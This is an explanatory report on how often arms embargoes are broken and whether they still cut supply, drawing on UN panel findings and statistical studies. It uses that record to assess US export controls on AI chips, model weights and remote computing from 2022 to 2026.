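# Arms embargoes and what their record predicts for controls on advanced AI

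## What is an arms embargo, and which parts of AI are now under similar controls?

An arms embargo is a ban on supplying weapons, and usually related help such as training or repairs, to a named country or group. Governments use embargoes to contain a war, weaken one side in it, or signal disapproval of a regime. Export controls are more routine and require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how can leave a country. Many cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the chips that train and run advanced AI from reaching China. It has also tried to control model weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model) and computing power rented over a network, but these efforts began later and have been less steady.

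### Who imposes an embargo, and whom it binds

The UN Security Council can order an embargo under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and every member state must then prevent sales and supplies to the target. Neighbouring countries and the large arms exporters matter most in practice. *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny* (Vorrath, 2024) traces how the wording of these orders has tightened. The 1992 resolution on Somalia only required states to stop deliveries of weapons and military equipment. Later amendments added direct or indirect financing, technical advice and training. Most UN embargoes still have no standard list of forbidden goods. States generally read the usual phrase, "arms and related material", as covering weapons, components, spare parts and ammunition, but it remains unclear how far it covers dual-use parts for drones or improvised bombs. Many embargoes exempt peacekeepers, or the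 security forces of a recognised government that is fighting rebels.

A committee of the Council's 15 members oversees each embargo. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Expert panels investigate violations and report to the committee, partly because most states don't answer the Council's regular questions about what they have done to carry out an embargo.

The European Union imposes its own embargoes, which bind its member states, according to a course by the EUNPDC, a European network of non-proliferation institutes. Some embargoes are only political commitments. For example, the EU's embargo on China, which Army Technology dates to June 1989, rests on a declaration, according to *Arms embargoes*, an archive from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, SIPRI counted 14 UN and 22 EU embargoes in force during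 2025.

Individual states can also impose arms embargoes. US export regulations list the countries under a US arms embargo as Country Group D:5. The list includes China, and the US rules on AI chips use it to define their targets. The link between arms embargoes and AI controls is therefore partly legal, not just an analogy.

An arms embargo forbids supplying a target with nearly anything military, subject to exemptions, while a dual-use control applies to a listed type of item, such as a machine or chip. Whether a seller needs a licence for a listed item depends on where it is going and why the government controls it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list and decides on licences. It may review applications case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which works much like an embargo on one product. Some lawyers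 describe this presumption as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

No Security Council resolution backs the AI controls. They apply outside the United States because it claims legal authority over many foreign-made goods that contain American parts or are made with American technology. The United States has also negotiated matching rules on chipmaking equipment with Japan and the Netherlands. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a wider forum where states agree on lists of dual-use goods, works by consensus, and SIPRI reports that a Russian veto has kept several proposed items off its list. A growing number of states have adopted controls on those items anyway.

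### One licensed sale, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes how a company may legally sell China a chip such as the H200, from the American designer Nvidia. Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants to buy a batch.

A seller has to establish who is really buying. One check is the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign firms that sellers need a licence to supply with controlled goods. The list covers only the firms and subsidiaries it names. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts how Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to licensing technology from American firms. In 2025 BIS wrote a rule to cover affiliates of listed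 companies, but suspended it for a year that November. Some sellers never apply for a licence. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million over sales to a Chinese military university that had been on the list since 2015.

To get a licence, the H200's seller must show that the chip falls below two limits, one on memory speed and one on "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it handles. The seller must also certify that American customers will not wait longer because of the sale, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. Officials then decide case by case. Sellers can respond to such limits by designing chips that fall just below them. When BIS restricted two Nvidia chips in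 2022, the company cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and legally sold the slower versions to China. Buyers who see a rule coming can also stockpile chips before it takes effect.

In a weapons sale, the buyer signs an end-user certificate, stating who will use the goods and promising not to pass them on. The H200 rule requires similar assurances in the licence application. The seller must describe how the buyer will secure the chips and screen its own customers, and must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These are assurances about the future, and they can fail if the buyer lies, or if it signs honestly and later loses control of the goods.

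The chips travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, where the government collects a 25% import tariff and an independent laboratory tests a sample. The test confirms what the chips can do, but not where they will end up. Any sale that passes through a third country adds another chance of diversion, in which goods approved for one buyer or place go to a forbidden one.

The last step, checking on goods after delivery, is probably the weakest. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China. The Somalia arms embargo offers a close parallel. The Security Council partly lifted it in 2013 but required the government to report on how it registered, stored and distributed its weapons. Vorrath writes that UN monitors found clear violations, yet the Council extended the arrangement a year later with more reporting duties.

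A licence also does not guarantee a sale. On 24 February 2026, more than two months after President Trump said that H200s could go to China, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

### Four ways to judge success

People who disagree about whether embargoes work are often measuring different things. Four tests recur:

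- Compliance: do suppliers obey the control?
- Supply: does less reach the target than it would have bought otherwise?
- Capability: is the target weaker, or later in getting what it wants, than it would have been?
- Conduct: does the target change its behaviour?

An invented case shows how far the answers can diverge. A government at war plans to buy 100 artillery guns this year, all from ten countries that then agree to embargo it. None of the ten approves a sale, but a broker, a private intermediary between buyers and sellers, gets 20 guns out through a neighbouring state with false papers. The leak rate is the quantity that arrives despite the control, as a share of what the target would have bought without it, so here it is 20%. An eleventh country, outside the agreement, sells the government 50 guns of an older design, which counts as substitution, not leakage. The army ends the year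 with 70 new guns instead of 100 and puts off its spring offensive until autumn, but the government does not alter its war aims. The embargo has succeeded on compliance (by the ten governments, if not by the broker), supply and capability, but failed on conduct. If the eleventh country had sold 80 guns, the embargo would have failed on supply too, even though the ten would have complied just as well.

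Published success rates depend on which test researchers use. Vorrath's review of earlier studies found much lower rates where researchers judged embargoes by changes in the target's behaviour rather than in its arms imports. Researchers can partly observe compliance through licensing records, but to measure effects on supply or capability they must estimate what would have happened without the control, and that estimate can be badly wrong. Changes in conduct are even harder to attribute to an arms embargo, because since the mid-2000s the Security Council has usually combined arms embargoes with asset freezes or other sanctions.

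The US government's stated aims for its AI controls are mostly to restrict China's access to advanced chips and slow its development of competing capabilities. By that standard, the lack of change in China's policies would be a poor reason to call the controls a failure. However, the US has sometimes used them as a bargaining tool. In July 2025, BIS dropped new licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. That exchange is closer to the conduct test, but the US got the concession by giving up some of its restriction on supply.

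### Chips, weights and services as things to control

Whether a control can work depends a good deal on the physical nature of what it covers. The three parts of AI that the United States has tried to control are physically very different.

| | Chips | Model weights | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk | One chip fits in a bag; training a leading model takes thousands, with servers, power and cooling | Almost none: a file that fits on a few drives | None: only requests and results cross the border |
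| Number of makers | Very few at the leading edge | Several developers, in the United States and China | Model developers, plus many data-centre operators |
| Ease of copying | Very hard: it takes a chip factory and a design | Trivial, and every copy is perfect | Users cannot copy the model directly, but can collect its answers and train another model on them |
| Cut-off after delivery | Weak: the seller can refuse repairs and updates, but the chip keeps working | None | Strong: the supplier can close the account |

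Chips are the part of AI most like weapons, so the record of arms embargoes probably applies to them most directly. The resemblance depends on there being few chipmakers, which may change. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) described the American lead in high-end chips as stable for now, with Chinese factories producing few working advanced chips, but warned that forecasts of Chinese capability have wide margins of error. Critics of controls interviewed or cited in the paper argue that the restrictions may themselves create new makers, as American limits on commercial satellite exports may have helped rival space industries. This risk is also why Washington controls chipmaking machines as well as chips, since other countries take longer to develop substitutes without the machines.

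Weights are more like a blueprint than a gun, because once someone has taken a copy, no inspector can recover it. Any control therefore has to prevent the first leak, which is already impossible for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The location of chips also affects the security of weights, because a developer that runs its model in a foreign data centre has to put a copy of the weights there. Winter-Levy notes that physical access would make it easier for the host state to steal them.

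A service, such as computing power rented over a network, resembles the training and technical help that modern arms embargoes forbid along with the weapons. The supplier stays involved for as long as the customer uses the service, so it can cut off access at any time. For years, though, American law did not treat most such use as an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network fell outside its regulations. As a result, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the same chip in a third country.

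### The main US steps, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the equipment to make them.
- November 2023: A broader rule catches the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China and, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains, extends the licence requirement to China-headquartered firms wherever they are located.
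- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, along with more chipmaking tools and 140 Chinese entities.
- January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide chip licensing and the first control on closed model weights, with most compliance due from 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).
- April 2025: The government halts sales to China of the H20, Nvidia's latest chip for that market, as Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes.
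- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales to China of the H20 and a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, with 15% of the proceeds to go to the US government.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that the more powerful H200 may go to China in return for a 25% fee.
- January 2026: BIS replaces the presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review.
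- May 2026: BIS confirms that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still need a licence for advanced chips.
- November 2026: A new rule requires licences for chips bound for five more countries and for data centres that give Chinese firms large-scale remote access, and removes the unenforced control on weights, as set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

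The line between legal and forbidden chips has thus moved in both directions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese firms could legally buy. Any leak rate for AI chips therefore needs a date, because an H200 that reached China in the summer of 2025 was almost certainly contraband, while one that arrived a year later could have been licensed.

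## How often are arms embargoes broken, and do they still reduce supply?

Suppliers break nearly every arms embargo, but most statistical studies find that embargoes reduce the recorded flow of weapons to their targets. One of the largest studies estimates an average reduction of about a third for small arms. Both findings can be true because an embargo counts as broken even if suppliers deliver fewer weapons than they otherwise would. Neither finding shows how many weapons move unrecorded, and researchers disagree about whether trade figures for neighbouring countries reveal these transfers.

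### Counting breaches

The aid charity Oxfam's *UN Arms Embargoes* (2006) found systematic violations of all 13 embargoes that the UN had imposed in the preceding decade. UN reports had named many of the culprits, but courts had convicted only a handful. The number of embargoes depends partly on how they are counted. Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman, in *United Nations Arms Embargoes*, a 2007 study by SIPRI and Uppsala University, listed 27 mandatory UN embargoes from 1990 to 2006. They counted a substantially rewritten order as a new embargo, so Liberia appears three times.

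*Arming the Embargoed* (Moore 2010) found, almost as Oxfam had, that exporting states had systematically violated nearly every international arms embargo. During the UN embargo on Yugoslavia, for example, Russia and the United Kingdom supplied missiles and combat aircraft engines to the embargoed forces. Moore used data on arms transfers between pairs of countries over time, with a two-stage model of how likely a violation was and how large. The best predictors were dependence on arms imports and the similarity of the two countries' alliances, and Moore concluded that suppliers break embargoes more for political reasons than for money. The data cover only official transfers between states, so they leave out private smugglers.

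Yet *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons* (Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti, 2021) cites Moore's study as evidence that most exporting countries comply with UN embargoes. Both descriptions are accurate if a few suppliers account for the violations. That seems to be the usual pattern, since *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Böhmelt, 2021) reports that official violations are rare and involve only a few states. An embargo counts as violated if even one supplier sells to the target, however many others refused and however little the target received.

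Breaches of arms embargoes continue. According to SIPRI, weapons reached embargoed recipients in Libya and Yemen during 2025, and North Korea supplied arms to Russia in defiance of a UN ban.

### Measuring supply

Brzoska (2008), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes*, examined 74 cases between 1990 and 2005 to see whether the embargo had changed the target's pattern of arms imports. It had a notable effect in about 30% of cases. Embargoes by several countries did better than embargoes by one, and wider participation and more serious enforcement also helped. This measure depends on where the researcher sets the threshold for "notable", and it ignores smaller cuts. It can also make substitution look like a failure of enforcement.

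*A quantitative analysis of arms embargoes* (Brzoska, 2009) scores embargoes by changes in the target's policy, by changes in the flow of arms, and by whether the governments that imposed them were satisfied. Other researchers rarely use the third measure. Governments give up fairly little by imposing an embargo, so they may regard even a partly enforced one as a success. That probably helps to explain why they keep imposing embargoes that let some arms through.

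According to Baronchelli and colleagues, Jennifer Erickson's 2013 study in the *Journal of Peace Research* found that embargoes restrained exports of both small and large weapons from 1981 to 2004. Bove and Böhmelt conclude from it that exporters often comply even without the threat of punishment. But they also cite a study which found that UN embargoes did not make Germany less likely to export arms to embargoed countries during the Cold War. Erickson studied the legal trade, so her results cannot show what embargo targets obtained on the black market.

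Baronchelli and colleagues provide the most detailed estimate. They studied exports of small arms and light weapons, a class that runs from pistols and ammunition to mortars and portable missiles, between 9,275 pairs of countries from 1990 to 2017. Their tool was a gravity model, which economists use to predict how much two countries will trade from their wealth and their ties to each other. In simplified form:

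*log of arms trade = a × (buyer under embargo) + b × (number of buyer's neighbours under embargo) + other influences*

The other influences include the buyer's military spending and whether the buyer is fighting a civil war. The model also compares each pair of countries with itself over time, so lasting differences between pairs do not distort the result. The estimate for *a* is −0.398. Because the model uses logarithms, this estimate implies that an embargo multiplies trade by *e*^−0.398, or about 0.67, a cut of 33%.

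Two checks lowered that figure somewhat. Some customs records may mix small arms with other military equipment, and when the researchers removed those records, the cut fell to about 23%. When they reweighted the comparison countries to resemble the embargoed ones in politics, conflict and other respects, it was about 29%. A quarter to a third is therefore a fair summary for recorded small arms. Even this could be too low, because the sample includes only years in which a pair of countries recorded some trade. If an embargo ended a pair's trade altogether, those years drop out instead of counting as a cut of 100%.

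The same study estimates that EU embargoes cut small-arms trade by 37% and UN embargoes by about 21%, but it doesn't clearly show that EU embargoes work better. The 95% range for EU embargoes runs from a cut of 19% to one of 51%. For UN embargoes, the study's standard errors imply a range from a cut of 44% to an increase of 10%, so the two ranges overlap between cuts of 19% and 44%. The UN estimate is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it, but this doesn't prove that UN embargoes have no effect. For military small arms alone, without sporting guns, the estimated UN cut is 27% and passes a looser test of significance. The study suggests that EU embargoes may work better because the EU is a smaller and more uniform group, which makes joint action easier.

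The way the study sorts embargoes may also push the estimated effect of UN embargoes towards zero. Many buyers were under both UN and EU embargoes, but the UN estimate treats buyers under only an EU embargo as free to import. Eight of the 27 UN embargoes listed by Fruchart and colleagues covered only non-government forces, such as rebels, and left the government free to buy. National customs figures could therefore hold steady even if the rebels got nothing.

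### How both findings can be true

In a hypothetical example, ten countries are under arms embargoes, and each would otherwise have bought 1,000 rifles this year. Every rifle that still arrives comes from a supplier breaking the embargo.

| Number of embargoes | Rifles each target would have bought | Rifles each target gets | Broken? | Supply cut by at least half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | No | Yes |
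| 2 | 1,000 | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 1,000 | 900 | Yes | No |

In this example, suppliers broke nine of the ten embargoes. Three embargoes had a notable effect, if that means cutting supply by at least half. Across all ten, 6,600 of 10,000 rifles still arrived. That 66% leak rate is bad, but the embargoes still cut total supply by 34%. The same set of facts can therefore produce something close to the findings of Moore, Brzoska, and Baronchelli and colleagues.

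The ten embargoes also vary widely around the 34% average. Three account for about four-fifths of the missing rifles, and none cut its own target's supply by close to 34%. Real embargoes seem to be similarly uneven. Klomp (2025), in *Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?*, pooled more than 150 estimates from earlier studies and found a weak but statistically significant average reduction in arms transfers, with large differences between studies. Mandatory, comprehensive embargoes imposed by several senders substantially reduced transfers of major weapons, especially in the first year. An embargo's design is therefore a better starting point for predicting its effect than the average.

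### Effects on the target's behaviour

Brzoska found that embargoes had much weaker effects on their targets' conduct than on their arms imports, although the link with policy change grew stronger the longer an embargo lasted.

Fruchart and colleagues measured behaviour in more detail, using yearly indicators matched to the purpose of each of the 27 UN embargoes. For the 16 meant to help settle a war, they looked at battle violence and whether the parties carried out peace agreements. For the five meant to strengthen a legitimate government, they looked at political statements and violence against civilians. For the six aimed at threats to global security, such as terrorism or nuclear programmes, they looked at political statements and actions. Behaviour improved in connection with an embargo in only a quarter of the yearly observations.

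This quarter is a share of yearly observations, not of embargoes, so a target that behaved better in two years out of eight would contribute two good observations and six bad ones. It also does not show that the embargo caused the improvement, since changes of leadership and the presence of peacekeepers also went with better behaviour in many cases. The sample contains no similar wars without an embargo, so there is no way to tell how many of the good years would have happened anyway. For arms flows, the same project relied on case studies of 17 embargoes and did not produce an average percentage cut to compare with the later estimates.

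### Do the weapons go in next door?

If embargoes mostly reroute weapons, the target's recorded arms trade will fall more than its actual supply. Neighbouring countries are an obvious route to check, because they can import weapons legally and their borders with the target may be poorly guarded.

*Friends and Neighbors in the Arms Trade*, a 2014 blog post by Ben Radford for Predictive Heuristics, is an early attempt to measure how embargoes affect arms imports. Using statistical models, Radford estimated that embargoed countries imported 63% less by value than they otherwise would have, while countries bordering them imported 38% more. The models controlled for domestic and international conflict, but a reader pointed out that countries near a civil war may buy weapons because they fear it will spread. Radford agreed that controlling for civil wars in neighboring countries would help. The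 post is weak evidence on its own, but the reader's objection applies to all research of this kind.

To separate the effect of an embargo from that of a nearby war, Bove and Böhmelt studied only countries with at least one neighbour at war, using data on 164 countries from 1960 to 2018. They used differences-in-differences, comparing the change in a country's arms imports when a warring neighbour came under a mandatory UN or EU embargo with the change over the same period in countries whose warring neighbours were not embargoed. Imports of major weapons, such as aircraft, armoured vehicles, artillery and ships, were about 70% higher in countries next to an embargoed neighbour. Exporters that sold less to an embargoed country also sold more to its neighbours. The effect was weaker for neighbours with a high international standing, and there was evidence of it only where relations with the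 embargoed country were not hostile. These findings are consistent with neighbours diverting weapons to the embargoed country, but Bove and Böhmelt stress that they have no direct evidence of weapons crossing a border.

Baronchelli and colleagues found no such pattern in small arms. In their main estimate, a country's imports were 0.2% higher for each embargoed neighbour, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Some embargoes exempt sporting guns, so sellers could in principle mislabel other guns as sporting, but sales of sporting guns to embargoed countries did not rise either. A country's imports were about 10% lower for each neighbour under a UN embargo, a drop that appeared in sporting guns but not in military ones. One version of the model gave some evidence of diversion: after the reweighting, imports of military small arms were about 14% higher for each neighbour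 under an EU embargo. That estimate was significant only at the loosest threshold, which a few of the study's many estimates would pass by chance.

The two teams studied different weapons, but this is unlikely to fully explain their disagreement, because Bove and Böhmelt report similar results when they count small-arms deals. The difference in weapons also makes the disagreement more puzzling. Rifles are far easier to smuggle than aircraft or ships, so if smuggling were the main cause of the rise in neighboring countries, the rise should be stronger for small arms.

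The design of the two studies probably matters more. Suppose a country starts buying rifles from a new supplier when its neighbour comes under embargo, and stops when the embargo ends. In Baronchelli and colleagues' model, these purchases cannot affect the estimate because the buyer and supplier had no trade before the embargo to compare them with. Bove and Böhmelt add up all of a country's imports, whoever sold them, and would catch the increase. If diversion tends to run through new suppliers, the small-arms study would miss much of it. That study also counts every embargoed neighbour, while Bove and Böhmelt count only those at war. Neighbours at peace have less need of smuggled weapons.

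The paper's own figure of 70% is also a poor guide to how many extra weapons arrived, even if something really did change in neighboring countries. To keep years without any imports in the data, the paper adds 1 to each value before taking its logarithm. A country that goes from no imports to one ordinary purchase then counts as a huge increase. By a rough calculation, if about three in every hundred observations made that jump, they alone would produce an effect as large as the one reported.

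Neighbours may also import more weapons for other reasons. Exporters who lose one customer may look for another nearby, and an embargo may convince the neighbours that the region is becoming more dangerous. Bove and Böhmelt found that countries next to an embargoed war were no more likely to fight another state. But such conflicts occurred in only 110 of 2,645 observations, and governments can buy weapons out of fear without fighting. Some of the additional imports probably reach embargoed forces, since UN investigators have accused neighbours of supplying them, but these studies don't show what share.

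### What biases the record

Secret trade is the largest gap in the evidence. In the ten-embargo example, suppose customs offices record only half of the 6,600 rifles that get through. A researcher would count 3,300 and report a cut of 67%, about twice the true cut. Some researchers have used arms makers' share prices to look for hidden sales, but most of the statistical work depends on what governments and public sources report. The gap is widest for rebels. Fruchart and colleagues found very little public data on transfers to non-government forces, especially of small arms and ammunition, the main items that reach them in violation of embargoes.

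The choice of targets distorts the record in more than one direction. Oxfam notes that the UN had embargoes in only eight of the 57 major armed conflicts between 1990 and 2001. If the Security Council tends to act late and on the wars that are hardest to end, embargoes will look less effective than they are, because war raises demand for arms. Baronchelli and colleagues estimate that civil conflict increases a country's small-arms imports by about 20%. An embargo that begins at the same time as a war could therefore cut supply and still leave imports no lower than before.

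Governments may also prefer to embargo countries that buy little from them, since they lose less business. Imports under an embargo would then be low even if the embargo had no effect. Baronchelli and colleagues reweighted their data partly to correct for this, and most of the estimated cut remained, but reweighting corrects only for differences that researchers can measure.

Studies of imposed embargoes leave out cases in which the threat of one succeeded. Fruchart and colleagues identified 21 threats of a UN arms embargo between 1990 and 2006. In two of them, over North Korea in 1993 and over Eritrea and Ethiopia in 2005, the targets improved their behaviour enough in the short term that no embargo followed. Such cases are probably too few to change the overall findings, since 16 of the 21 threats led to an embargo within a year.

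Demand can also fall while an embargo is in force, for example because the war ends or the money runs out. Arms transfers after an embargo ends give a rough indication of whether this happened. Fruchart and colleagues found no significant arms transfers to Angola, Haiti, Libya or the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia between the end of their embargoes and the end of 2006. Perhaps those countries had wanted few imported weapons for some time, in which case the embargoes explain less of the low imports in their final years. By contrast, after the embargo on Eritrea and Ethiopia expired in May 2001, Russia resumed deliveries of combat aircraft to Eritrea that year and to Ethiopia in 2003, which suggests that the embargo had been holding back orders.

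Losing imports may have little effect on a target with large stocks or its own arms factories. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia had both, and could meet its own needs and still supply weapons to other embargoed forces. Buying ahead also makes an embargo's effect harder to measure. If a country doubles its purchases in the year before an embargo, its imports will then appear to fall sharply, even though it has only bought the weapons earlier. That might account for part of the strong first-year effect in Klomp's review.

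It is unclear how common such stockpiling is. Fruchart and colleagues found that recorded deliveries of major weapons rose significantly after a threat only for Eritrea and Ethiopia and for Sudan, and in those cases the buyers had signed the contracts before any public threat. But the gap between threat and embargo was usually short, and a government may hear privately that an embargo is coming. The data were also worst for small arms, which are the easiest weapons to buy quickly.

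### What newer studies add

Since 2024 several researchers have looked for the effects of embargoes in data other than trade records. *Targeting profits* (Klomp 2024) found that the revenues of major international defence companies fell significantly after an embargo. Revenues should have changed little if the companies had replaced the lost sales through secret channels or new customers, so the finding supports the view that embargoes restrain large suppliers. A target may still make up the lost supply from other sources.

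Kuo and Spindel (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Arms Embargoes*, traced where conventional weapons came from and concluded that UN and EU embargoes rarely prevent states from getting them. The embargoes did push states to change suppliers, and middleman countries that sell arms without making them were crucial to getting round the restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with a cut of a third if both claims describe the total supply of the same weapons. The two findings fit together better if a target can nearly always find some seller but gets fewer weapons. If new suppliers take time to find, one would also expect embargoes to have their largest effect in the first year, as Klomp found.

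Two other studies examine what happens when embargoes do reduce supply. Dizaji and Murshed (2024), in *External arms embargoes and their implications for government expenditure*, studied 48 countries from 1990 to 2017. Their theoretical model implies that fewer arms imports could make internal conflict either more or less likely, depending on how the government and the rebels respond. Jadoon and Early (2024), in *Embargoes, weapons, and violence*, used data from 1989 to 2004 and found that a government whose army has been weakened by an embargo may use more violence against civilians. This effect was smaller when the government got weapons from suppliers that ignored the embargo or had never joined it. These weapons can therefore undermine an embargo's military purpose while reducing some of its harm to civilians.

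The evidence is also ageing. The main samples of arms transfers end between 2004 and 2018, and Vorrath finds little recent systematic evidence on whether UN embargoes work, although reforms in the 2000s did improve compliance. Fighters in embargoed conflicts have increasingly used drones and improvised bombs. Many of the components are civilian goods, which probably don't appear in arms trade statistics.

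## How do weapons reach a country under embargo?

Most of the large shipments that UN investigators have traced needed a government's help. Some states arm an ally directly. Others sign for weapons and pass them on, or license an export without checking where the weapons will go. Private brokers connect these governments to the embargoed buyer and to each other. Weapons also leak from armies that are allowed to import them, and fighters increasingly build their own from civilian parts.

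### Governments that arm an ally

Libya has been under a UN arms embargo since 2011, and the states that back its rival camps have broken it fairly openly. According to Vorrath, who draws on UN expert panels' reports from 2016 to 2022, most transfers to General Khalifa Haftar's forces came from the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, while the Government of National Accord in Tripoli got its equipment from Turkey. Russian supplies reached eastern Libya by air through Syria. The embargo also forbids sending mercenaries, but Russia's Wagner Group had up to 2,000 people on Haftar's side, along with combat aircraft, and about 5,000 Syrians fought for Tripoli. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, an institute of the US Defense Department, lists drones, surface-to-air missiles, artillery and armoured vehicles among the items Russia and Turkey sold to the factions.

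In January 2020 many of the governments involved met in Berlin and promised to respect the embargo, which already bound them. Clear signs soon emerged that deliveries were continuing. Naval patrols could stop only a small part of the equipment because so much of it came by air.

Sponsors often defend their actions with legal arguments. In 2011, France told the UN that it had air-dropped weapons in Libya because civilians under threat had no other means of protection. When UN experts later asked about French military activity there, France cited a Security Council resolution urging states to fight terrorism. Vorrath considers it unclear whether the embargo or the counter-terrorism resolution takes precedence.

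Western governments also undermined their own bans on arming Iraq in the 1980s. Britain's guidelines during the Iran–Iraq war ruled out lethal equipment for either side. In December 1988, after a ceasefire, three junior ministers relaxed the rules for Iraq without telling Parliament. Customs officials still prosecuted directors of Matrix Churchill, an English company that had sold Iraq machine tools suitable for making munitions. British intelligence had known about the sales, partly from one of the directors. The trial collapsed in 1992 after a former minister, Alan Clark, conceded in court that he had known the likely use was military. Sir Richard Scott's public inquiry concluded in 1996 that the government had given Parliament misleading answers. The United States, which also refused to sell Iraq weapons, approved exports of civilian helicopters that the Iraqi military could use.

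### Neighbours that import and pass on

Weapons can reach an embargoed country through its neighbours, though trade statistics leave it unclear how many do. Liberia had been under a UN embargo since 1992. In July 2000, Ukraine approved the export of 113 tons of ammunition, about five million cartridges, to neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, as Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001) recounts. The Ivorian head of state, General Robert Guéï, had signed the end-user certificate. Ukraine said it had tried to authenticate the certificate and had sent a representative with the flight. Most of the cargo still went to Liberia on another plane.

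Authenticating the certificate could not have prevented this, because the man who signed it was part of the scheme. The shipment was worth about $250,000, or five cents a round, so even a poor government could afford a lot of ammunition.

Liberia passed weapons on to the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel army in neighbouring Sierra Leone that was under its own embargo. The UN's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2000), which contains an expert panel's report, found that nearly all the weapons shipped to the RUF had passed through at least two other countries, and that the last was almost always Liberia.

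### Brokers, papers and aircraft

A broker's skill lies largely in making each step look legal to the people who handle it. The same panel reconstructed one delivery in detail:

1. On 10 February 1999 the head of Burkina Faso's presidential guard signed an end-user certificate. It authorised a company in Gibraltar to buy weapons solely for the country's defence ministry.
2. On the strength of that certificate, Ukraine licensed its state-owned arms exporter to sell the weapons.
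3. A British company, acting as agent for a Ukrainian carrier, flew 68 tons of cargo to Burkina Faso on 13 March. It included anti-tank weapons and surface-to-air missiles.
4. Within days most of it went on to Liberia, largely aboard a jet owned by Leonid Minin, an Israeli businessman of Ukrainian origin. A company in Monaco operated the jet, which had a Cayman Islands registration.
5. From Liberia, supplies for the RUF typically travelled by road or helicopter to a town near the border, and then by truck into rebel territory.

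In the paperwork, the first three steps were an ordinary sale between two governments. Burkina Faso denied passing anything on and showed the panel weapons that it said had come from the shipment. The panel relied instead on flight records, photographs of the aircraft being loaded and interviews with people who had been on board. McMahon (2001), reporting on the Security Council's debate, noted that the panel faulted Ukraine for a lack of diligence but did not accuse it of a blatant violation.

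Other brokers forged their certificates. Pecos, a front company in Guinea, supplied false Guinean certificates to the network of Victor Bout, an arms dealer who controlled more than 50 aircraft. According to The Slovak Spectator (2001), UN investigators found that Pecos had smuggled thousands of Slovak assault rifles from Uganda to Liberia, as well as a Kyrgyz helicopter gunship that had been under repair in Slovakia. Slovak, Kyrgyz and Moldovan authorities stopped several more helicopters in 2001, but several tonnes of helicopter parts got through. This suggests that checks at the supplying end can work, at least against bulky and unusual goods.

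Export checks can fail even when officials try to verify the buyer. In 2002 a dealer in Belgrade supplied Liberia with about 200 tons of weapons and ammunition, mainly from old Yugoslav stocks. According to UN News (2002), the same aircraft had two sets of papers, one listing arms for Nigeria and the other listing drilling equipment for a mine in Liberia. RFE/RL reported that Yugoslav officials had asked for extra confirmation that Nigeria was the buyer, but the brokers gave them forged certificates.

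Aircraft registration also helped hide arms flights. Liberia's government gave the Sierra Leone panel a list of seven aircraft on its register, but the panel identified more than 15 others flying under the Liberian flag. Airport authorities seldom intervened, even at the main refuelling stops.

Buyers under embargo have found ways to pay for weapons. The United Nations' *Expert Panel on Liberia Presents Report to Security Council* (2001) summarises evidence that Liberia financed its breaches mainly with revenue kept outside the regular budget. Some of this revenue came from its shipping register, under which foreign owners pay to fly the Liberian flag. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Liberia Violating Sanctions* describes four transfers that investigators traced from the register's American agent to San Air, a company involved in many of the arms shipments. Armed groups can also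 avoid banks, as militias in the Democratic Republic of the Congo did by trading minerals for weapons.

### Makers that look away

Human Rights Watch argues that exporting governments in central and eastern Europe had little reason to ask where weapons would end up. A sale supported the local arms industry and brought in hard currency. If the weapons turned up in a country under embargo, the government could say it had exported them legally. A manufacturer with a valid licence can say much the same.

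Companies can also avoid an embargo through licensed production. Kirkham and Flew, in *Strengthening Embargoes and Enhancing Human Security*, warn that it lets a company set up a factory in a country that has not joined the embargo or enforces it poorly. Because the weapons are not exported from the company's home country, that country's export controls may not apply.

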